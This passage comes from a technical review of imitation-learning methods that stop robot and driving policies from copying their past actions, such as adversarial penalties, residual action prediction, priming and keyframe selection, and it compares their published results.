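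The adversary did much worse in Seo and colleagues' experiments than in its original 2020 paper. On Hopper, it raised reward from 293 to 1,086 in the original paper, but in the later experiments it made no difference with two frames and lowered the score by almost 11 points with four. It clearly helped in both papers only on Walker2D. The papers used different demonstrations and network sizes, and Seo and colleagues used a bottleneck weight ten times as large and usually an adversary weight of 0.1 instead of 2. The 2020 gains therefore depend on the setup, though these results don't show which change mattered.

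Results also conflict for the bottleneck alone. The bottleneck raised Walker2D's reward in 2020, but in these tests it lowered the score with two frames from 53.0 to at most 44.3.

The HalfCheetah rows should be read with caution because Seo and colleagues chose which inputs to hide using the simulator's documentation, which disagrees with the robot's model file. According to the model file, the policy received five velocities and lost four joint angles. The task was still partly observed, but it wasn't the velocity-hidden task they had intended.

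They also tried the penalty on a Decision Transformer, a larger network that treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. The average score rose from 20.7 to 26.1 on Hopper and from 23.9 to 32.6 on Walker2D. The standard errors were 4 to 7 points, so the gains are uncertain.

### Whether less leakage explains the gains

The kernel penalty produced the lowest leakage on held-out recordings in all eight robot settings, as measured by its own kernel statistic. This is weak support because training had directly reduced a closely related statistic, and the reductions were small. On Walker2D with two frames, the statistic fell by only about 1.5%, although the score rose by almost 27 points.

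Seo and colleagues also estimated leakage separately with MINE and found less than in history cloning in six of the eight settings. One of the two exceptions was Walker2D with two frames, which had the largest gain but an estimated leakage of 0.2705, against 0.2685 for history cloning. Both estimates are noisy, and a small change in average leakage could affect a few critical moments. But the penalty may also help partly as a general restraint on the features.

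α is hard to choose in practice. Too small a value leaves the previous action in the features, and too large a value removes information needed for control. On Walker2D, raising α kept reducing the penalized leakage, but the lowest leakage did not give the best score. Seo and colleagues picked α by running the policies, using 10 or 100 on the robots and 1,000 in CARLA, and they say that choosing it from recordings alone remains an open problem. History cloning has no such setting, so the comparison slightly favours the methods that do.

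Regularization cannot supply information that is missing from the history. On a second CARLA task, carla-town, none of the methods achieved meaningful imitation. Seo and colleagues think the likely cause is that almost 60,000 of the 100,000 training examples paired the same observation with different actions.

### Information about older actions

Both methods penalize only information about the most recent past action. In 2021, Wen and colleagues described the shortcut more broadly, as predicting the current action from several earlier ones. A policy given a long history might therefore switch to copying an older action.

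The penalty partly discourages features that encode older actions, because successive actions are related. In the braking example, copying the action from two steps ago would still be right 90.5% of the time if each repetition is independent of the earlier ones. Features that encode this older action reduce the conditioned adversary's uncertainty about the previous action from 0.286 bits to 0.120. They reveal a little over half as much as features that encode the previous action, so they get a smaller penalty.

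The penalty can be completely ineffective when movement is periodic. If a robot repeats its stride exactly, its action one full stride ago equals its current action, so an adversary conditioned on the current action can already predict the earlier one without the policy's features. The policy could copy its previous stride without raising the penalty, and might fail when the robot stumbles and needs a different movement.

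The published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens. Two frames show the effect of only one past action, and four frames show the effects of three. The kernel penalty's average gain on the robots was 13.0 points with two frames and 10.5 with four, a difference too small to attribute to older actions. Either method could be extended by replacing the previous action with a list of several past actions, though neither paper tested this. The change would also remove more of the useful information about movement, and examples with similar lists would be harder to find in a batch.

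### Later robot policies

No research group other than Seo and colleagues seems to have published a test of the kernel penalty. They tested it only in simulation and said that settings with image-based or noisy observations need more work. Chuang and colleagues had already worked with images in 2022, but they changed the network's structure instead of adding an adversary.

Many robot policies are now diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action. They often use action chunking, outputting a short sequence of actions at once. Both penalties are designed for policies that output one action at a time, so an engineer would have to decide whether to condition on the first action of the sequence or on all of it. *BPP* (2026) examines whether these newer policies still learn false correlations from their history.

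Some newer methods deliberately put past actions into the features. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a compact memory to reconstruct the robot's past actions, then uses that memory to guide a diffusion policy. Its own method learns to steer a pretrained robot policy using the interaction history, while the policy's action network stays frozen. An adversary trained to remove past actions would work against a memory trained to reconstruct them. Which approach is better depends on the task. A walking robot can usually choose its next step from its current position and speed, but a robot that has to press a button three times needs to know how many times it has already pressed it.

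## Separate pathways for the current frame and the history

The adversary and the kernel penalty act on a single set of features that encodes both the road and the past, so removing information about the past can also remove information about the road. Two designs from 2022 divide the work between two networks and give the current frame its own pathway to the decision. A single frame contains little direct evidence of the previous action, so this pathway lets the policy respond to the road without helping it copy that action.

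The designs differ in what one network passes to the other. In Chuang and colleagues' residual action prediction, one network processes the history and passes on features that help predict a change in action. In priming, which Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, one network roughly predicts the action from the current frame and passes this prediction to another network, which also receives the whole history.

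### Predicting the change in action

Residual action prediction trains two networks at the same time on the same recordings:

1. The memory network receives the observation history and learns to predict the residual action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁.
2. The policy network receives the current frame and a list of features mₜ from inside the memory network. It learns to predict the action aₜ.

A stop-gradient separates the two networks. Training normally sends an error back through every layer that contributed to it and adjusts each one. The stop-gradient lets the memory network's features pass forward but blocks the action error from passing back, so the memory network learns only from the error in the residual. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the action error by encoding the previous action in the features.

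At a red light, the residual is zero while the car waits and jumps when the expert sets off. The previous action doesn't help predict the jump, because the expert was braking just before every one of these frames. The memory network has to use something that does change, such as the light turning green.

A network trained on the residual target can also take the shortcut of always predicting "no change", which is right on most frames. Adding that output to the previous action would recreate the copying rule. But the network doesn't need any information about the previous action in its features to make this prediction, so the policy network would receive little from it and would have to rely on the current frame.

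In CARLA, both networks also estimate the car's speed. The training loss gives the action or residual error a weight of 0.95 and the speed error a weight of 0.05. The memory features therefore probably contain an estimate of speed as well as signs of a coming change.

### What the information bound guarantees

Chuang and colleagues start from a measure of useful memory, I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). This is the amount that the memory features reveal about the current action to someone who already knows the previous one. Features that contain only the previous action score zero. The measure is hard to compute, so they derive a lower bound that is easier to optimize:

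1. Anyone who knows aₜ₋₁ can subtract it from aₜ to get rₜ, or add it to rₜ to get aₜ. The two carry the same information, so I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = I(mₜ; rₜ | aₜ₋₁).
2. In terms of uncertainty H, this is I(mₜ; rₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁).
3. Extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁) ≤ H(rₜ | mₜ).
4. Subtracting the larger quantity gives the bound:

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

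The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by making the residual easier to predict from the features, which is the memory network's task.

The bound does not guarantee that the previous action disappears from the features, because features that contain both the residual and the previous action score just as well as those that contain only the residual. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that training does not reward including the previous action and that a network with limited capacity and data will tend to drop it.

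That argument holds for the original measure but not entirely for the bound. The gap between the two sides is I(rₜ; aₜ₋₁ | mₜ), the information about the residual that the previous action would add to the features. Training can close this gap by encoding some information about the previous action in the features. For example, a driver at full throttle can only hold it or ease off, so knowing the previous action helps predict the direction of the next change.

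An invented example suggests how strong this incentive might be. Suppose the action has a fixed average, a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.95 between successive steps. A linear prediction from the previous action then explains 0.95², or about 90%, of the variance of the next action. The residual, meaning the next action minus the previous one, has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10, and its covariance with the previous action is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. The previous action therefore explains (−0.05)² / 0.10, or 2.5%, of the variance of the residual.

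The incentive to store the previous action is much weaker when the target is the residual, though it isn't zero. By the same calculation, the residual also explains 2.5% of the current action's variance. Features that contained only the residual would show, for example, that the driver is pressing the pedal harder, but not how far down the pedal is. The policy needs the current frame to work that out.

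The adversary that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020 directly penalizes information about the previous action. Residual prediction only stops rewarding most of that information, but it doesn't require training two networks against each other.

### Results of residual action prediction

Chuang and colleagues tested the method in NoCrash with the speed withheld and on robots with image inputs. The driving results are the average number of successful drives over three training runs, and the robot results are rewards. In new weather, successes, collisions and timeouts add up to about 50 for most of the methods tested, so those counts are probably out of 50. The other driving counts are out of 100.

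| Test | History cloning | Residual action prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, regular traffic | 67.1 ± 10.8 | 78.1 ± 0.9 |
| Training town, dense traffic | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| New weather, regular traffic | 26.0 ± 6.5 | 39.3 ± 5.8 |
| New weather, dense traffic | 6.0 ± 2.9 | 19.0 ± 2.7 |
| New town, regular traffic | 27.0 ± 5.0 | 40.7 ± 7.0 |
| New town, dense traffic | 15.3 ± 2.9 | 25.7 ± 4.2 |
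| Hopper | 740 ± 35 | 894 ± 38 |
| Walker2D | 614 ± 107 | 800 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 615 ± 41 | 914 ± 115 |
| Ant | 746 ± 96 | 860 ± 68 |
| Reacher | −81 ± 8 | −62 ± 7 |
| Humanoid | 258 ± 3 | 372 ± 20 |

The method did better in all twelve tests. In dense traffic in the training town, timeouts fell from 36.1 to 23.3 and collisions from 30.2 to 25.0. The drop in timeouts is consistent with less copying, because in many of history cloning's failures the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again.

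In dense traffic in the new town, timeouts fell from 52.0 to 30.7, but collisions rose from 43.3 to 50.3. A car that keeps moving has more chances to hit something. The reported outcomes in this test total more than 100 for both policies, so the exact numbers are doubtful.

Chuang and colleagues also measured how often the cars crossed junctions on a green light, which NoCrash doesn't reward directly. The share of crossings made on green rose from 30.6% with history cloning to 66.3% with their method, a large improvement in responding to the scene.

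In the frozen-history test, 16.18% of the decisions to drive became decisions to stop, compared with 40.88% for history cloning. The probe for the previous action had an error of 0.0750 on the memory features, compared with 0.0483 for history cloning.

Both results are consistent with the intended explanation, but neither isolates the effect of the residual target. A policy with a direct route for the current frame probably relies less on its history for every purpose, so freezing the history should change fewer decisions. The higher probe error could also mean the memory features contain less information of every kind.

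### How much the two pathways contribute

Chuang and colleagues trained several variants of their system for dense traffic in the training town. Comparing them helps separate the effect of the two pathways from that of the residual target.

| Version | Successes in 100 drives |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| Memory trained to predict the previous action | 47.0 ± 5.1 |
| No stop-gradient | 45.0 ± 5.3 |
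| Memory trained to predict the current action | 41.3 ± 1.9 |
| History cloning | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Two networks, both given the full history | 23.7 ± 3.1 |
| Memory network alone | 0 |

The memory network failed every drive when used alone, whether its predicted change was added to the previous action or a controller chose actions from its features. Chuang and colleagues conclude that residual training erases necessary information about the scene. Adding up predicted changes also leaves every error in the action, with nothing to correct it.

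The result hardest to reconcile with their theory comes from training the memory to predict the previous action. Its features should then contain exactly what the method tries to exclude, yet the policy completed 47.0 drives. That is almost 13 more than history cloning, compared with a gain of 18 for the full method.

Some of this gain may come from speed information. The memory network has to compare frames to infer the previous action, and it also learns to estimate speed directly. The policy network has no speedometer in this test, and adding a speed reading greatly improved single-frame cloning in the 2021 tests. Training a memory network to predict only speed would show how much of the gain comes from speed, but the published ablations don't include that version.

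The two pathways seem to account for 7 to 13 of the 18 extra drives, and the choice of the residual as the target for the other 5 to 11. The lower estimate for the pathways comes from training the memory on the current action, and the higher one from training it on the previous action. With three training runs per version, the five-drive difference between the previous action and the residual as targets could be due to chance. The difference of almost 11 drives between the current action and the residual is more convincing.

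Adding a second network helps only when one of the two has no direct access to the earlier frames. When both networks received the full history, the system did worse than ordinary history cloning and timed out in 48.7 drives. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the additional parameters made copying easier.

Another experiment addressed copying from older actions by giving the memory network additional targets, each comparing the current action with one further back. Two targets gave 52.6 successes and four gave 50.7, so extending the method to older actions made no measurable difference in this test.

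### Guessing the action from the current frame

Priming keeps the full observation history as an input to the network that makes the decision. A smaller task comes first, in which a priming network g sees only the current frame oₜ and makes a rough estimate of the action, ζₜ = g(oₜ). The main network f receives both this estimate and the full history õₜ, and outputs the final action. Each has its own loss, averaged over the recordings:

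priming loss = average of ℓ(g(oₜ), aₜ)

main loss = average of ℓ(f(õₜ, ζₜ), aₜ)

Here ℓ is absolute error in CARLA and squared error on the robots. The first loss is the ordinary single-frame cloning loss. The two networks train together, and a stop-gradient prevents the main loss from changing the priming network.

The estimate adds no information, because the current frame is already part of the history, and the main network can still copy the previous action. Wen, Qian and colleagues argue that the estimate changes which solution training finds. The network can use the estimate more easily than it can work out the previous action from several images, so it starts with a rough response to the scene and then learns to correct it. Their title refers to using one shortcut to prevent the network from learning a worse one.

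A small regression problem illustrates the effect. A two-layer network was trained on 1,000 points with x between 0 and 1, using noisy values of 1.5x⁵ + 2x as labels. In this range, the function is close to 1.5x⁴ + 2x, but the two diverge quickly when x is above 1. The network received x and a second input, which was 0, x⁴ or x⁵. The table gives its root-mean-square error for x between 1 and 2, outside the training range.

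| Second input | Error against the x⁵ function | Error against the x⁴ function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.126 | 8.838 |
| x⁴ | 9.062 | 0.258 |
| x⁵ | 0.243 | 9.075 |

All three networks had nearly the same error in the training range, but their behavior outside it depended on the second input. With x⁴ as the hint, the network learned the wrong function even though all its labels came from the right one. A hint can therefore lead training to a bad solution as easily as to a good one, and you can't tell which from the error in the training range.

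### What the theory assumes

Wen, Qian and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about two functions that fit the training data closely but differ on the test data. One is linear in the network's inputs, and the other can have any form. By this theorem, a simplified model of a wide network will, at a particular point in training, be close to the linear function on both sets of data. If the rough estimate is one of the inputs, a network that follows it is computing a linear function.

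The formal version assumes a network with two layers, of which only the first is trained. The network must be wide compared with the number of inputs d, and the number of examples n must be much larger than d. The inputs must have the same average and covariance in training and testing, and their coordinates must be independent after rescaling. Under these conditions, the distance from the linear function on test data is at most of the order of

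d^(−α/3) + √(d/n)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1/4. The first term shrinks very slowly as d grows.

These conditions differ greatly from those in the experiments. The driving policies used deep image networks trained until they converged, while the theorem describes a shallow network at one chosen moment. Even the regression example falls outside the theorem, because its test inputs have a different average from its training inputs.

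The requirement that both functions fit the training data closely is also a problem in driving. In 2021 experiments without a speed reading, single-frame cloning had more than twice the held-out loss of history cloning, so the estimate from the current frame may fit the recordings much worse than copying does. The theorem makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish that this is why priming works in CARLA.

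### Results of priming

The table compares priming with three baselines. One averages the outputs of single-frame cloning and history cloning, a simple way to combine the current frame and the history. The driving results are the number of successes in 100 NoCrash drives with the speed withheld. The robot results are rewards in tests that added noise to the joint velocities instead of hiding them.

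| Test | Single-frame cloning | History cloning | Average of both | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 44.9 ± 6.7 | 78.4 ± 11.6 | 84.1 ± 5.0 | 89.8 ± 1.4 |
| Regular traffic | 37.6 ± 6.1 | 67.1 ± 10.8 | 75.8 ± 3.6 | 81.1 ± 4.0 |
| Dense traffic | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 41.7 ± 3.1 | 49.3 ± 3.6 |
| Hopper | 589 ± 94 | 628 ± 99 | 504 ± 47 | 1,124 ± 135 |
| Ant | 4,198 ± 433 | 2,922 ± 1,266 | 4,659 ± 396 | 4,798 ± 304 |
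| HalfCheetah | 489 ± 77 | 639 ± 121 | 729 ± 50 | 1,448 ± 74 |

Priming had the highest average in every row, but in dense traffic, averaging two ordinary policies gave half of priming's gain over history cloning, and on Ant it did nearly as well as priming. The robot rewards in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) are more persuasive evidence for priming on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where it scored about twice as much as averaging did.

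In dense traffic, priming reduced timeouts from 36.1 to 12.0, close to the 11.1 of single-frame cloning, but collisions rose from 30.2 to 39.4. Residual action prediction completed a similar number of drives but had 23.3 timeouts and 25.0 collisions. Both papers report the same results for history cloning in this test, so the comparison is fairly direct. Priming seems better at getting a stopped car moving, and residual action prediction at avoiding collisions.

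With priming, freezing the history changed 27.89% of the decisions to drive, compared with 66.43% for history cloning. The reduction is large, but the baseline is far above the one Chuang and colleagues reported, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful here.

Wen, Qian and colleagues also changed the estimate's throttle to 0 and then to 0.75 while keeping the images the same. The final action changed most when the car was about to start moving and less once it was in motion. This is useful because the current frame is usually enough to decide whether to start, while the history helps with adjusting speed.

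### What passes between the networks

Wen, Qian and colleagues tried all four ways of assigning the current frame and the full history to the two networks. The results are for dense traffic.

| Input to the first network | Input to the main network | Successes | Timeouts | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | Full history | 49.3 | 12.0 | 39.4 |
| Full history | Full history | 37.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
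| Full history | Current frame | 31.7 | 40.0 | 28.3 |
| Current frame | Current frame | 13.8 | 11.9 | 74.9 |

The version that feeds the history to the first network and the current frame to the main network closely resembles residual action prediction with a memory trained on the current action. But it completed only 31.7 drives, compared with 41.3 for the version by Chuang and colleagues. The main difference is that the first network passes on a finished action, while the memory network passes on features.

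If the history pathway outputs a complete action, that action is probably a copy of the previous one, and the main network can output it unchanged. The high number of timeouts fits this explanation. A separate pathway for the current frame is therefore not enough if the history pathway supplies a copied action.

In priming, giving the main network a finished action estimate works better than giving it features. Early features from the priming network gave 39.8 successes and late features gave 44.8. The action estimate gave between 49.3 and 51.4, with little difference between the points where it entered the main network. Removing the stop-gradient lowered successes to 44.4 and raised timeouts to 17.1.

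Training the priming network fully before starting the main one gave 47.3 successes, 9.8 timeouts and 43.4 collisions. Wen, Qian and colleagues suggest that the main network relies too heavily on a good estimate if one is available from the start. The policy would then behave more like single-frame cloning, which rarely stalls but often fails to brake. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

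### When the current frame is misleading

Both designs work best when the current frame contains most of what the policy needs. Wen, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't always, as when a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago is now hidden behind a car. The current frame then shows a clear road, so the priming network may output an acceleration that the main network has to override using the earlier frames. They also list as a limitation that poorly chosen inputs to the priming network can make the policy worse.

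Residual action prediction could fail differently in the same situation. While the expert holds the brake steady for the hidden pedestrian, the residual is zero. The memory network can predict this without encoding the pedestrian, who isn't visible in the current frame either. Its training loss would then do nothing to preserve the reason for staying still. Chuang and colleagues did not report a separate test of such cases.

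The problem gets worse as the delay between a cue and the choice that depends on it grows. *TRACE* (2026) deals with robot tasks in which the cue may no longer appear in either the current frame or a short observation history. It adds a separate memory to an existing policy through small adapter networks and leaves the policy's main network and imitation loss unchanged. The design therefore keeps the two pathways separate but doesn't use a residual target.

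*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) measures the value of history by I(aₜ; hₜ | oₜ), the information that the history hₜ adds about the expert's action aₜ beyond the current frame oₜ. The measure fits the case of the hidden pedestrian well, because the earlier frames help predict braking that has no visible reason in the current one.

However, this measure alone doesn't discourage copying. In expert recordings, the previous action often predicts the next one better than the current frame alone does, so a memory that stores the previous action would count as informative. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by conditioning on the previous action instead of the current frame. But then remembering the pedestrian during steady braking doesn't raise the measure if the previous action already predicts the braking. An ideal target would reward remembering the pedestrian but not the braking, and recordings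 alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

### Learning when to use the history

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Memory Policy*, let the current observation decide whether the history enters the decision at all. Their robot policy always uses the current image and the robot's own state. A small gate network receives the same two inputs and outputs 0 or 1:

combined features = current features + gate × history features

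When the gate is 0, the history has no effect on the action. Training the gate together with the policy didn't work well, because the policy tended to use as much history as possible and overfit. A penalty on using history was hard to tune across tasks.

Gao and colleagues train one policy with memory always on and another with it always off, then compare their action errors on held-out recordings. They label a moment as needing memory if the policy without it has a significantly larger error. They train the gate to predict these labels, then freeze it and train the final policy on all the recordings.

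Gao and colleagues tested the gated policy on RoboMimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks that need little or no memory. A standard policy with 120 steps of history did much worse than one with 16 steps or none. The gated policy stayed competitive with the policy that had no history, because the two errors were similar on these tasks and the gate was nearly always off. They attribute the damage from long histories to overfitting and distribution shift, and don't single out copying.

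Labelling moments by held-out error could be unreliable where copying is strong, because the copycat shortcut lowers that error and a copying policy may therefore appear to need its memory. In CARLA with the speed withheld, a gate trained on these labels might stay on for much of a drive. Labelling moments by closed-loop results would avoid this problem but require running the policies.

The gate can turn the history on only if the current image or the robot's state suggests that memory will help. A van with a pedestrian hidden behind it may look like any other parked van. The gate would then have to turn on for every parked van, which brings back the risk of copying, or stay off and leave the policy without the earlier frames that showed the pedestrian.

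## Tasks that need long memory

In one robot test, the policy has to move two handfuls of marshmallows from a large bowl to a small one and then press a red button. The small bowl may already contain marshmallows from an earlier trial, so its contents don't show how many handfuls the robot has added, and the policy has to remember dropping the first one. Other tests require it to search drawers without repeating itself, or to put an object back where it came from. Single-frame cloning avoids copying, but it can't solve such tasks reliably.

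Most recent work on these tasks uses diffusion policies that output actions in blocks. The studies of copying in CARLA and MuJoCo used regression policies, which output one action at a time and are trained to minimize its error, so it isn't obvious that the newer policies copy at all.

### Too little dependence on past actions

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that diffusion policies have the opposite fault and are less predictable than the expert. They measured this by dividing the expert's action prediction error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy is more predictable than the expert, as history cloning was in the older tests.

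On three simulated manipulation tasks, regression policies with a long history again had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies' ratios were roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the expert's, so their actions were much harder to predict. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use past actions too little.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions along with the coming ones:

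(âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ)

The robot carries out only the new actions, but the training loss covers the whole sequence, so the policy has to retain information about what the robot did. The 2020 adversary is meant to remove that information.

To save memory, Torne and colleagues first train the image network on two frames and freeze it. They store its output for every frame, then train the rest of the policy on long sequences of stored outputs. They can also use the reconstruction of past actions to choose what the robot does next. The policy generates several candidate sequences, and the robot follows the one whose past actions best match those it took. Choosing among five candidates instead of taking the first raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

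The table gives success rates in percent from 100 trials across three random seeds. Short history means the current frame and one earlier frame, and long history means 16 time steps. PTP stands for past-token prediction.

| Task | Diffusion, short | Diffusion, long | Diffusion, long + PTP | Regression, short | Regression, long | Regression, long + PTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
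| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Return a block (ALOHA) | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
| Long Square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |
| Average | 49.5 | 16.5 | 80.7 | 31.3 | 64.8 | 67.8 |

Torne and colleagues trained on 50 and 100 demonstrations for the last two tasks, which need long memory. Past-token prediction greatly improved the diffusion policies with a long history but added only three points to the regression average.

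They also tested diffusion policies on four real tasks, using 50 to 200 demonstrations for each. The average success rate was 70% with past-token prediction and 15% with a short history. Policies with a long history but no past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. When the robot had to replace one roll of tape with another, past-token prediction succeeded in 80% of trials, while both baselines failed every time.

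### How far this conflicts with the copycat findings

As in earlier work, regression policies had ratios above 1 on Square, Tool hang and Transport, which is usually a warning sign of copying. Unlike in that work, a long history raised their success on all three tasks, from 19% to 78% on Square. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that a policy's history is hurting it.

A low ratio is just as hard to interpret. A diffusion policy picks one of the expert's options at random, whereas a regression policy averages them, which makes its actions steady. If some demonstrators went left around an obstacle and others went right, a diffusion policy may go left in one block and right in the next. Its past actions will then predict its next action poorly, however much it uses its history. Past-token prediction may help by making the policy stick to its choice. Failure may also lower the ratio, since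 a robot that keeps missing its target probably moves erratically.

These results don't overturn the earlier evidence from CARLA, where freezing the history changed many of the policy's decisions. Torne and colleagues didn't run that test on their diffusion policies. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

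### Whether action blocks explain the difference

Predicting actions in blocks makes copying less effective during training. For the driver who repeats the previous action 95% of the time, copying predicts the next step with 95% accuracy, but averages only about 79% over the next ten steps. Over 50 steps, the average falls to 59%, not much better than guessing.

*BPP* tested longer action blocks on a simulated robot that types the password 1112134 on nine buttons. A trained probe estimated the number of buttons already pressed from the policy's features. When the policy predicted blocks of 10 actions, the probe's error was 7.2 times as large on the policy's own runs as on expert recordings. With blocks of 50, it was 2.9 times as large. Longer blocks also led to more correct button presses. They had little effect on a policy that received the true count as an input, so the benefit came from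 better use of history.

A policy trained to predict 50 actions did much better than one trained to predict 10, even though it carried out only 10 before predicting again. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning to predict further ahead, which doesn't require the robot to act for longer without new observations.

Torne and colleagues found that a long history also worked when the robot carried out one action at a time. With past-token prediction, lengthening the history from two observations to 16 raised success from 13% to 85% on Square and from 2% to 81% on Long Square.

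Action blocks probably help explain why a long history does less damage in some newer tests than it did in CARLA. But they don't explain why diffusion and regression differed in Torne and colleagues' success tests, because both kinds of policy carried out eight actions at a time. The diffusion policies that failed with a long history also did so despite using blocks.

### Retests of past-token prediction

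Later experiments make the gains from past-token prediction look less general. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the original diffusion policy already predicted past actions. They trained policies with and without this prediction, using a different network from the one Torne and colleagues used. Predicting past actions helped with long histories on two tasks at the usual amount of data, but made less difference when data were scarce. The run-time check made almost no difference, with 176 successes in 200 trials against 175 on Square, and 190 against 188 on Push-T.

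The choice of network may explain part of the disagreement. Torne and colleagues used a transformer called DiT, which Agarwal and colleagues found did badly with long histories even after they enlarged it. Some of the rise from 16.5% to 80.7% may therefore come from compensating for an unsuitable network.

The three groups also disagree about freezing the image network. Torne and colleagues treat it as a way to save computation without hurting performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that it contributed to success on most of their tasks. In *BPP*, freezing it lowered the share of correct button presses from 55.5% to 43.5%. *BPP* froze a network trained on single observations and didn't combine freezing with past-token prediction, so the three results aren't directly comparable.

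*BPP* reports that on real robots, past-token prediction helped when past movements revealed how far the task had progressed. In a drawer search, the arm pulls away the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key. Reconstructing that movement doesn't tell the policy which happened, and past-token prediction didn't help it find the key.

### False correlations beyond copying

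*BPP* argues that copying is one case of a more general problem, which is that demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of possible histories. For example, if each of ten moments in a task could go three ways, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories, and 200 demonstrations could cover at most 200 of them. Experts also make few mistakes, so histories with a missed grasp or a second attempt are especially rare in the demonstrations. A feature of the history may therefore predict the expert's action in every demonstration but be useless after the robot's first mistake.

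They tested this in the password task by training the image network to predict the true number of buttons already pressed, which should have been an ideal training signal. This made the count more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The share of correct presses fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

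The network had learned to count in a way that worked only on the experts' histories. This is good evidence that copying isn't the only danger, though it comes from one simulated task. A policy that starts to fail also produces histories less like the experts', which may have made accuracy drop further.

Zhang and An (2026) identified one such false correlation in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* They studied a policy whose memory holds 32 timestamped frames, spaced evenly over the whole episode. In one task, the robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times, then press a button. Demonstrators worked at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

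Zhang and An paused the robot twice, for five seconds each time. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 trials on this task and from 44 to 10 on a similar one. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early, as if it had kept working during the pauses. When the researchers kept the pauses out of the memory, successes returned to within three of their original count.

They also changed the time stamps but not the frames. When the clock ran at 1.5 times normal speed, successes fell to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When it ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. This is another case of causal confusion, although the policy isn't copying its last action.

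The failure comes partly from the time stamps and partly from the idle frames, which take up space in memory. A policy trained without time stamps therefore still succeeded in only 21 and 14 trials with pauses. Adding pauses to the training data didn't remove the failure and made the policy worse at counting. Removing stretches that returned the scene to an earlier state recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining.

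### Selecting a few history frames

*BPP*, short for Big Picture Policies, reduces the number of possible histories by keeping only frames that record a relevant event, which it calls keyframes. These keyframes are policy inputs and are unrelated to the keyframe weighting of 2021. For example, a keyframe might show marshmallows dropping into the bowl. A robot that missed twice before its first successful scoop then has the same keyframe as a robot that succeeded on its first try.

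An engineer defines the event for each task, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, looks for it. In the drawer search, the model has to say whether a drawer is open. It checks images from the robot's wrist cameras once a second and answers yes or no. The method keeps a frame only when the answer changes from no to yes:

K = {t : φ(oₜ) = 1 and φ(oₜ₋₁) = 0}

Here φ is the model's answer, where 1 means yes. If a drawer stays open for five seconds, this rule keeps one frame instead of five. The policy receives the selected frames and the current observation.

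Gemini 3 Pro, the model used in the experiments, takes about three to five seconds to return each answer. During training, the method hides any selected frame less than three seconds old so that the policy learns to act before the answer arrives.

The table compares this method with others on a real two-armed robot. All the policies predicted blocks of 50 actions.

| Task | Demonstrations | Single-frame cloning | History cloning | Past-token prediction | Selected frames |
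|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 200 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 250 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 200 | 0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle (partial credit) | 200 | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 70% is relative. The average rose about 22 points, from 31.8% with past-token prediction to 53.6%. This average combines three success rates with the puzzle's partial-credit score. Selected frames and past-token prediction each solved the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 trials. The drawer search also had 18 trials, so its 33.3% represents six successes.

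History cloning did worse than single-frame cloning on two tasks. On the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to scoop again when the gripper was already full. It seemed to be replaying a sequence from the demonstrations rather than just repeating its last action.

Selecting frames introduces its own errors. The vision-language model sometimes mistook an empty drop for a successful one, which made the robot press the button too early. In some mug trials, the robot had to choose where to go so soon after the grasp that the model's delayed answer hurt performance. Supplying the correct frames from the start raised success in the mug task from 60% to 70%. Most of the failures had other causes, such as dropping the key inside a drawer, which never happened in the demonstrations.

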